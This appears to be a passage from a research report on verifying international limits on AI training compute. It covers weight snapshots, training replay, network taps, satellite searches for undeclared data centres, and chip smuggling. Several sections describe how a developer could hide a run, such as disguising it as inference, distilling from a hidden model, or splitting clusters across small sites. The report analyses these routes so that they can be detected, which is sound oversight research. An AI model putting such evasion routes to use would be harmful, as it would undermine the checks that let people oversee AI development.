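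Suppose a reinforcement learning job uses 6.9 million chip-hours and spends 80% of them (an invented share) producing attempts. Even a perfect classifier would label only 1.4 million chip-hours as training, well below the 3.5 million that the verifier is looking for. If the developer produces attempts on separate chips, their power pattern could be much the same as when they answer customers' questions.

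Rahman and Tajdari tested something similar by mixing training with inference to disguise the training. Their original classifier recognised only 52% to 60% of these jobs. After they trained it on other disguises, it recognised 87% to 100%. A reinforcement learning job could have the same mixture without any attempt at disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp did not include reinforcement learning in their recordings, and neither did Kimpson, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it.

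The verifier therefore needs to find out where the model's output goes, using network records because power meters can't show this. Answers to customers leave the cluster, while attempts generated for reinforcement learning go to other machines inside it.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the verifier would need taps inside the data centre because training traffic stays on the internal network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks.

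The traffic contains customers' messages and the developer's secrets, so the verifier shouldn't receive a copy. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests that the taps send the verifier hashes of the traffic while the developer keeps the data. The verifier would later choose records at random, and the developer would have to load the matching data onto a secure computer on the developer's site. That computer would check the data against the declared jobs, partly by re-running the work, and give the verifier only the kind of result both sides had agreed on.

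Random sampling can reduce the number of records the verifier has to check. If an undeclared run produced 0.8% of the records, a random sample of 500 would have a 98% chance of including at least one. The verifier would still have to recognise that the record didn't belong to a declared job. Sampling would also miss traffic that didn't pass through a tap, such as traffic between chips inside the same server. That gap is small if every connection between servers has a tap, because a server with eight of the hypothetical chips could perform only about 10^23 FLOP in a year.

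Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the share of computing that went into training, would be enough to catch secret AI development. His system would identify each use of a model, giving much more detailed evidence than options A and B, but it is still an untested working draft. He wants it to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 chips at $35,000 each, that would be less than $350 million, and ideally less than $35 million.

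These checks would also produce false alarms, because a faulty chip or a software bug could make an honest developer's record fail. If developers could blame every failure on a bug, the checks would deter nobody, but treating every bug as cheating would soon destroy an agreement. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, with the developer disclosing more at each stage.

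### Limiting communication between groups of chips

The verifier could make training harder instead of trying to recognise it. It could divide a cluster into small groups of chips and limit how much data passes between them. Scher and Thiergart explored using network equipment to enforce such limits.

The idea relies on the fact that training a large model requires sending far more data between groups of chips than answering questions with it does. Suppose a model has 290 billion parameters, and the groups must exchange a two-byte value for each one after every training step, or 580 gigabytes in total. With a limit of one gigabyte a second, the exchange would take nearly ten minutes, compared with about a second for a whole step in an ordinary large run. The same connection could carry more than 100,000 pages of text a second, which is plenty for questions and answers.

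The groups have to be small enough that none could complete a prohibited run alone. A group of 800 of the hypothetical chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP run on its own in a year, while a group of 64 could perform only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. The verifier can inspect the equipment that enforces the limit, which is easier than judging whether an unusual power pattern is innocent.

The main objection is that chips don't have to communicate after every training step. Researchers are developing methods that exchange data less often or send less of it, and the verifier would have to tighten the limit as these improve. A limit that prevented ordinary pretraining might also leave much of reinforcement learning unaffected, because the chips producing attempts send mostly text and only occasionally need a new copy of the model.

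A tighter limit could also interfere with legitimate work. Some models are too large for a small group of chips, so answering a question may involve heavy traffic between groups. Developers also need to load new models and move work away from faulty servers. The limits would be most practical on clusters declared for inference only. If the agreement still allows some training, the developer would need separate clusters without such limits, which the verifier would have to monitor by other means.

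## Testing whether declared jobs and models are what the record says

A job declared as something else leaves no unexplained chip time in compute accounting. For example, the hypothetical developer could log six weeks of customer inference on 6,900 chips while using the chips to train an undeclared model. That would provide almost 7 million chip-hours, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Overstating the compute used in a training run has the same effect. If the developer declares a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that took only 2 × 10^25, it has a third of the declared chip time left for another run.

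The verifier therefore has to test whether large declared jobs matched the developer's descriptions. Power readings can suggest that a chip was training, but not which model it was training. To find out, the verifier can pick a chip and check which model's weights it held, or pick a model and check what training produced it.

### Snapshots of the weights on each chip

While a chip trains a large model, its memory holds part of the model's weights, known as a shard. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using these shards as evidence of what each chip did. The scheme has five steps:

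1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies the shard to the developer's storage and computes a hash of it.
2. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The developer reports each hash to the verifier, along with a hashed training transcript of the run that produced those weights.
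4. The verifier picks chips at random and inspects them. It confirms the serial numbers, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
5. The developer loads the real data and checkpoints onto a computer that both sides trust. This computer re-runs a short stretch of training and tests whether the result matches the shard.

The timing has to be random because a developer that knew when the next snapshot was due could put other weights in memory first. Once the chip has stored the hash, the developer can't substitute a different shard. A shard contains millions or billions of values, so an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce the same shard.

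If a chip took part in an undeclared run, its snapshots should match none of the declared transcripts. The developer has to provide transcripts for small runs too, because a shard with no transcript could have come from a run of any size.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose an undeclared run used a share *p* of the chips. A randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − *p* of not being one of them, and the probability that *n* such chips all miss the run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the verifier sets this equal to the miss rate it is willing to accept and solves for *n*, it gets:

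n = ln(miss rate) / ln(1 − share of chips used)

For a 95% chance of detection, the miss rate is 0.05. On the hypothetical fleet, using unrounded shares, this gives:

| Undeclared run | Share of chips used | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP over a year | 7.9% | 37 |
| 10^25 FLOP in 30 days | 9.6% | 30 |
| 10^25 FLOP over a year | 0.8% | 377 |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP over a year | 0.4% | 755 |
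| 10^24 FLOP over a year | 0.08% | About 3,800 |

Slowing a run down only slightly lowers the chance of catching it, because the verifier has more opportunities to inspect chips. If the verifier inspected 30 chips every month, it would have about a 95% chance of catching the 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP. Over a year, it would make 360 inspections and have a 94% chance of catching the year-long run. Shavit found that making a run up to 100 times longer reduced the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time increased the chance.

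Shavit calculated that a verifier would need 771 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 100,000 H100s. This is more than the 377 above for two reasons. He assumed that the developer could use each chip's full theoretical peak, so the run would need only 314 chips for a year, compared with about 800 at 40% MFU. He also allowed for chips that took part but had not logged a snapshot. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the verifier would need 24,300 inspections a year, equal to almost a quarter of the number of chips in the fleet.

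Shavit's figures apply to runs that reach twice the size limit. A snapshot from the first half of such a run would not prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped the run before reaching the limit. To catch runs at the limit, a verifier can halve the size in the calculation, as in the 755-chip row.

Shavit expected one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so inspecting 377 chips for a single developer would take less than half of one person's time. He estimated that checking 10 million chips worldwide for runs of this size would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

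### When an inspected chip reveals nothing

The formula assumes that inspecting a chip that took part in a run always reveals the run. At Shavit's suggested rate of one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that trained for 30 days would have a 95% chance of logging at least one, which raises the number of inspections needed for the 30-day run from 30 to 32. If faults or missing data hid the run on half of the chips that took part, the year-long run would need 755 inspections instead of 377.

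Other gaps are harder to quantify. Different programs store weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware has to find the right part. AI chips also do work that involves no model weights, such as climate simulation. Shavit had no reliable way to tell such work from training, so he expected to exempt some chips from logging. If 10% of the hypothetical developer's chips were exempt, they could carry out twelve runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year without logging a snapshot.

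Many existing chips also lack the security features the scheme needs. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and estimated that developing it would take one to five years. For now, the inspection numbers are what a verifier could achieve if the hardware existed.

### Re-running parts of a training run

A snapshot is only useful if the verifier can tell a genuine training transcript from a false one. Repeating every run in full would show which transcripts are genuine, but it would take as much computing as the original training, so the practical alternative is to repeat short segments.

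Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed this approach to settle disputes over who trained a model. The developer saves regular checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and measures how close the result is to the next checkpoint. The verifier has to accept small differences, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time.

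These differences build up. Jia and colleagues tested two image-recognition networks, each trained for 200 passes through 50,000 images. They measured the error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller network, the error was about 0.001 when they repeated a single training step and about 0.95 when they repeated the whole run, so the full copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Segments therefore have to be short, but saving one checkpoint per pass, as many developers already do, kept the error well below 0.95.

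To save effort, Jia and colleagues had the verifier repeat only the segments with the largest changes in the weights, where they expected to detect forgery. Other researchers later found ways to forge records that passed these checks. The scheme was also meant only to make forgery cost at least as much as honest training, which is enough to deter someone who wants to claim a stolen model cheaply, but a developer hiding a run from a treaty body might be willing to pay more.

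### Proving which data a model trained on

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, *proof-of-training-data*, which requires that the developer be unable to pass off a false dataset as the real one, even with a large computing budget. They kept the partial re-running and added two tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment.

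A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has not trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. One way for the verifier to test the transcript is therefore to check whether each checkpoint shows this advantage on the data listed just before it.

In the other test, the developer computes a random seed from hashes of the whole dataset, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one character of the data gives a completely different order, so the developer can't easily invent a dataset afterwards to fit checkpoints it already has.

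Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens, and also tested published models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their new tests used 1% of the data and took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any re-running. When they joined two separate runs and presented them as one, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data listed before the join.

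Another experiment used a model trained on data that the transcript left out, which is closer to the problem of undeclared training. The extra data, added in one segment, was either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code. The memory test missed both, because a verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. But the weights changed by an unusual amount in that segment, and re-running it gave a clearly different result.

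A smaller addition to a few segments could escape both checks. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer added data to ten of them without leaving an obvious jump in the weights. If the verifier re-ran 30 randomly chosen segments, it would use 3% as much computing as the original run and have only about a 26% chance of picking at least one of the ten.

The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer can't fix the order of data the model hasn't produced yet. And the verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggested running the tests on an isolated computer that both sides trust, but left the design to later work.

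### More exact replay

Recent projects have tried to remove the tolerance for small differences, or to make checks more frequent. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters using software that performs every operation in a fixed order. An auditor can repeat any step on a different type of processor and should get the same result, down to the last bit. Even a tiny amount of undeclared data would then change the result of the step that used it, although someone would still have to check that step. The team hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps. The team works for Gensyn, which makes the software, and acknowledges that fixing the order slows training.

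*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training update in a signed chain, with a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. The system repeats randomly chosen updates while training continues, and the verifier can later check whether a finished model belongs to the chain. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and the security argument assumes the developer can't copy or alter that program. This assumption may be reasonable for research competitions, but a verifier would want stronger protection against a large company or a state.

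*OVIG* (2026) still tolerates normal hardware differences but compares gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights. Many earlier checks measured only the distance between two checkpoints, which can hide differences in how they were trained.

### Finding unlogged continued pretraining

To find unlogged continued pretraining, the verifier can compare the last declared checkpoint with the weights the developer is using now. If their hashes match, the developer is still using the declared weights.

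Comparing hashes of a model's weights can detect much smaller amounts of training than compute accounting can, because it would reveal a change to even a single weight. Inspectors checking random chips would need more than 30,000 inspections to catch a year-long run of 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit on further training.

The verifier first has to check that the weights it receives are the ones in use, because the developer could hand over the declared checkpoint and answer customers with a different model. Shavit suggested that chips could also log snapshots of the weights they use during inference. Alternatively, the verifier could adapt the partial re-running described by Baker and colleagues. It would pick logged customer requests at random, run them through the declared model with the same settings, and compare the answers with those in the log.

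Even when the hashes differ, there is often an innocent explanation. Developers fine-tune models, use reinforcement learning and convert weights to a lower precision so that the model runs faster. The verifier should ask for a record of every step between the declared checkpoint and the weights in use:

| Explanation for the difference | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|
| Conversion to lower precision | Repeat the conversion and look for an exact match |
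| Fine-tuning on stored data | Re-run random segments and add up the computing used |
| Reinforcement learning | Re-run some updates and check where the model's attempts came from |
| No record | Treat the difference as undeclared training until the developer explains it |

The size of the change in a model's weights is a poor guide to how much training took place. A developer can use a lot of computing on very small adjustments that barely move the weights, or use little computing on large adjustments that move them a lot. The verifier therefore has to test the recorded training steps. Reinforcement learning is the hardest to test because the stored records of the model's attempts could be false or incomplete.

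Undeclared training can also come before the declared run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would manage training data, gives the example of a developer that trains first on its own private data and then on the trust's. Jia and colleagues showed that a statistical test could detect this earlier training, because newly created weights follow a known random pattern. At least one layer stopped fitting the pattern after an average of seven updates to the smaller of two networks and one update to the larger. Later work showed that a forger could still pass this test with conveniently chosen starting weights, so Choi and colleagues fix the starting weights with a seed.

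If a model starts from an older model's weights, Jia and colleagues require a valid record for the older model too, and so on back to a model trained from random weights. Baker and colleagues include a related rule that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history, so a model in such use with no record is itself evidence of a violation.

### Models the verifier never sees

A verifier can compare weights only if it has both sets. If the hypothetical developer trained a model with 10^25 FLOP and stored it for later, there would be no weights in use to compare with a declared checkpoint. If only a small internal team used the model, the verifier would need snapshots from the chips running it. Checks on released models therefore can't rule out all undeclared runs.

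A hidden model can also influence a declared one through distillation. Suppose the developer secretly trains a model, uses it to write a trillion tokens of text, and trains a declared model on that text. The declared model's transcript could be entirely accurate. Every segment would pass when the verifier re-ran it, and the hashes would match the data. But the transcript would omit the computing that went into the hidden model.

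Jia and colleagues describe a related problem in model theft, where someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The copy has its own weights, so it won't exactly match the original.

To find a hidden model, the verifier has to ask where large batches of synthetic data came from and request the training record of the model that generated them. It can also look for the computing used to generate the data. If the hidden model had 290 billion parameters, generating a trillion tokens would take about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 6% of the computing in a 10^25 FLOP training run. That work would look like ordinary inference. The hidden training run would use much more computing, so finding it still depends mainly on checking the chips.

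### Zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2026

One of the main problems with re-running is that someone has to handle the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could solve this by letting the developer prove that a calculation on private data was correct without revealing the data. The developer first publishes hashes of the data and weights, then produces a proof that the verifier can check quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model gave a certain output, proofs of the training steps themselves, and proofs that the training or the resulting model had some agreed property.

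Proofs of complete training steps have mostly involved small models. According to *VeriLoRA* (2025), an earlier system called zkDL took under a minute to prove one pass of training for image networks with tens of millions of parameters. *VeriLoRA* extends the technique to large language models by proving only the training of an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed.

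*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving one adapter update on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on the size of the adapter, and that checking the proof took less than a hundredth of a second. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 updates one after another would take about 47 hours and cover 20 million tokens. A large pretraining run uses trillions of tokens and changes all the weights.

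*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving facts about the finished model, such as how well it predicts text chosen by an auditor. The time the proof takes doesn't depend on how long the training took. But a verifier looking for undeclared training needs to know how the developer produced the model, which the proof omits by design.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang give two reasons why existing methods of proving a training run don't scale. The first is that they take too much computing. The paper cites Baker and colleagues' estimate that a proof would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. At that rate, proving a run of 10^25 operations would occupy the whole hypothetical fleet for nearly 4,000 years. The second is that existing proofs use exact arithmetic, while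 AI chips round their results, so the developer proves a close imitation of the calculation its chips performed.

The proposed system would require the developer to prove only randomly chosen training steps, using the chips' own arithmetic. The developer would publish hashes of the training plan, data and starting weights in advance. During the run, the chips would hash intermediate results, and network taps would provide an outside record of the traffic between servers. The verifier would then choose which steps the developer must prove.

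| Work | What the developer proves | Model size | Time or overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One pass of full training | Tens of millions of parameters | Under a minute |
| *VeriLoRA* | One adapter update | Up to 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Properties of a finished model | Up to 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Random steps of pretraining | 405 billion (planned) | 2–10% extra training cost (estimated) |

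The last row is a design target that nobody has demonstrated at that scale. Most of the estimated overhead comes from making the chips give exactly repeatable results. The team expects a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and lists thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

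### Why a perfect proof covers only one run

Even if researchers solved all these problems and a developer could prove every operation in a training run without overhead, the proof would establish only that a particular program, applied to particular data, produced particular weights. As with the 40-run log, valid proofs of 40 runs would not rule out a 41st. Shavit encouraged companies to publish hashes of their training transcripts, but acknowledged that this would not prove they had trained no other models.

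Perfect proofs would still improve compute accounting, because the verifier would know exactly how many operations each declared run required. The verifier would still have to estimate MFU.

To rule out other runs, the verifier has to check that the chips were working on the proved runs. If it inspected 377 random chips from the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 and every snapshot belonged to a run that the developer had proved, it would have good evidence against an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP on that fleet. The proofs would prevent the developer from matching a snapshot to a false transcript, and the random sample would show whether any runs were missing. This evidence would not cover an undeclared cluster.

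## Looking for clusters that were never declared

A verifier can inspect chips, read logs or meter power only at sites it knows about. To rule out an undeclared cluster, it has to show that no building outside the declared sites holds enough chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. It can search for such a building, or track chips and check whether any went missing on the way to a declared site.

How a verifier can search for undeclared clusters depends on its powers. A national regulator can order an electricity company to hand over customer records, but a treaty body usually can't do that in a country it suspects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore groups ten methods by the access they need. Some, such as satellite imagery, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Others need its approval, and the rest need agreed rules about the hardware.

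### How Epoch AI finds and confirms data centres

The largest public search of this kind is Epoch AI's catalogue of AI data centres. It lists 96 sites with a combined 15,100 megawatts for computing equipment, an average of about 157 megawatts each. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 147 megawatts, close to the average for a listed site, if the developer kept it all in one place.

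Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or another database. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for freshly cleared land or for buildings like those the company has elsewhere. They found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, this way after reading about them in the press. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

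Cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI's researchers then look for permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. The researchers also estimate the computing equipment's power from the number and size of the cooling fans, and expect the estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

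Thermal images can show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt unit with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling equipment was in place on the roof but uniformly cold, so SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, concluded that the unit wasn't running yet.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that sites in the catalogue held 15% of the world's leading AI chips. That percentage dates from the catalogue's launch. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the catalogue then covered 13 large American sites, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by that time. The search had aimed only at large sites, so the low figure is little guide to how many sites a thorough search could find. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated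 that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%.

Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports or permits published by local governments. A developer hiding a cluster would avoid all three if it could, so a verifier shouldn't treat 46% as the chance of finding a hidden cluster. Much of the other 54% belongs to companies whose purchases are already known, so it isn't necessarily hidden.

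### What satellites miss below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-class chips. Their evidence is a single project, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones.

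A wide search would also produce false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings (an invented rate), the verifier would have to rule out 10,000 buildings by other means for every million searched.

Satellites are probably worse at detecting smaller clusters, because these need less distinctive cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building that small with a row of them would stand out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

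Some large sites also lack the usual signs. The standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

Whether a run needs a site large enough to see depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish. This table uses the example's speed and 1,470 watts per chip:

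| Run size (FLOP) | In 30 days | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 96,000 chips, 142 MW | 32,000 chips, 47 MW | 7,900 chips, 12 MW |
| 10^25 | 9,600 chips, 14 MW | 3,200 chips, 4.7 MW | 800 chips, 1.2 MW |
| 10^24 | 960 chips, 1.4 MW | 320 chips, 0.5 MW | 80 chips, 0.1 MW |

A 10^25 run completed in 30 days is at the edge of what satellites can reliably detect. Over 90 days it needs only about 3,200 chips, too few for satellites to detect reliably. If the limit is halved to allow for a split run, even the 30-day run needs only 4,800 hidden chips and about 7 megawatts. Finding nothing in satellite images is therefore weak evidence against a hidden 10^25 run. It is much stronger evidence against a 10^26 run, unless the developer took a year or more or disguised the building.

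More efficient chips will make undeclared clusters harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a training run that needed 14 megawatts on one generation of chips would need about 5.5 megawatts on chips released two years later.

The 10-megawatt figure also assumes that nobody tried to hide the site. If someone did, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judged that a state could put 100,000 chips on the seabed but probably wouldn't, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs and satellites could detect the construction work. They thought underground sites and buildings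 disguised as ordinary industry were more likely.

### Electricity records and intelligence

A data centre uses a lot of electricity day and night, while demand at most commercial buildings falls when people go home. A regulator with access to utility records can search them for steady, high demand, but many other customers show the same pattern, including smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which use hundreds of megawatts.

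A verifier looking for smaller sites has many more candidates to check. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The year-long 10^25 run would need a site between those two sizes.

Utility records also miss any site that generates its own power. Companies increasingly do this openly to avoid waiting for a grid connection, so a private gas plant isn't suspicious in itself. A state could also use naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough to power the whole hypothetical computing fleet.

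Power records and satellite images have different weaknesses, so a verifier with both can narrow its list of suspected sites much further than with either alone. For example, a data centre that looks like a warehouse from above may use twenty times as much electricity as a warehouse should. Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors can help with underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but don't work well for searching a whole country.

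Intelligence agencies can look for other traces, such as unusual chip rentals, payments or hiring. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects this to be harder than finding secret weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. He considers clusters of about eight H100s effectively undetectable. Eight chips would need over a century to complete a 10^25 run at the example's speed, but they are enough to develop some of the research ideas that reduce the compute later runs need. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other country's help.

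A verifier that suspects a site holds an undeclared cluster needs a way to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. An AI agreement could copy this rule, although Scher notes that no country has ever used it.

### What smuggling shows about missing chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smuggling since then gives some idea of how many chips can disappear between the seller and a known data centre. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance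 for undetected smuggling.

At the example's speed, 660,000 H100s could complete more than 800 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year, though the chips are probably scattered among many owners. An owner that obtained chips illegally would have a strong reason to leave them out of a declaration, even though the smugglers were trying to get around export controls, not to deceive a verifier.

Other evidence also suggests large numbers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of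 exports to China. If the whole difference were chips at $35,000 each, it would come to about 91,000 chips. Trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

Criminal cases provide firmer evidence about smaller quantities. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice charged four people over the export of 400 Nvidia A100s to China, and said investigators had stopped two more shipments. The following month it announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in another case. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $35,000 each, that would be about 4,600 chips, more than the 3,200 needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. So a single smuggling operation can handle enough chips to matter to the verifier.

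Investigators have also hidden location trackers in some shipments, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025), which cites Reuters. They tracked only selected shipments already under investigation, so the trackers can help build a case but can't show that all other chips arrived where they should.

Allegations about what particular developers did with smuggled chips are much harder to judge. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that its own review showed DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That December, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using newer Nvidia chips that smugglers had installed in data centres outside China, then dismantled and shipped after the sites had passed inspection. Nvidia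 said it had seen no evidence of this and that the method seemed far-fetched. If true, the report would show that counting the chips once is not enough, and that a verifier has to return or leave cameras in place.

### Spreading a run across many small sites

A developer could also divide a hidden cluster among several buildings. If it split the 9,600 chips for a 30-day run equally among ten sites, each site would need about 1.4 megawatts, well below what satellites can reliably detect. The main obstacle is that distance slows the communication that ordinary training needs after every step.

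Newer methods such as DiLoCo let each site train separately for a while before merging its results with the others. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* mentions an early 10-billion-parameter model trained this way. That model, INTELLECT-1, learned from about a trillion tokens, which takes roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026 Covenant-72B's developers reported that participants connected over the internet had trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

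That is only about a twentieth of a 10^25 FLOP run. The largest centralised runs are much bigger. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about its chips and training time, GPT-4.5 would have used between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the example's speed, at least 250 times as much as Covenant-72B. But Covenant-72B was about halfway to the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so decentralised training is a more immediate problem for a verifier enforcing a low limit.

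Volunteers on ordinary internet connections also face much worse conditions than a company with its own fibre-optic cables. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across more than one data centre, according to Transformer, though it's unclear how many or how far apart they were. A rich developer could probably spread a run over several sites much more efficiently than the public projects have.

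Heim and Pilz told Transformer that fears about training across several sites were overstated. They said that only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity for the largest runs, even across several sites, and that governments could watch those companies' chip purchases. New cables between the sites would also require conspicuous construction work. This argument is good for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more but weaker for runs of 10^25, because the chips for a 90-day run would cost only about $112 million at $35,000 each, and the developer might be able to rent existing cables. Reinforcement learning could weaken the argument further, because the sites need to exchange updates less often.

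### Following chips from the factory

Splitting a cluster across several buildings makes each one harder to find, but the developer still needs the same number of chips. Because few companies make advanced chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking chips to keep working for clusters too small to find by searching for buildings.

In Koopmanschap and Barten's version, the verifier follows each chip from the factory through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored building. The rules forbid transfers to anywhere else, and any factory that the verifier can't track has to stop production. Because each chip has its own record, a missing batch of 800 is as easy to detect as one of 80,000. Chips from a secret factory would escape this tracking, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody today could secretly build a factory capable of making frontier AI chips. Thieves could still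 take chips in transit, which is easier when they need only a few. The analysis also covers only technical feasibility, not whether chip makers and their governments would accept such a system.

Tracking does little to account for chips that manufacturers have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work on public records would still leave about a million AI chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is far too high to rule out an undeclared run, because a million of the example's chips could complete a 10^25 run in seven hours.

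The older chips will at least make up a shrinking share of total computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the chips sold before tracking began would provide about 40% of total computing power after one year and 16% after two. That would help if the verifier's main concern were a secret project keeping up with the largest developers. It would help much less with a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP, because 3,200 old H100s could still complete a run of that size in 90 days, as long as they kept working.

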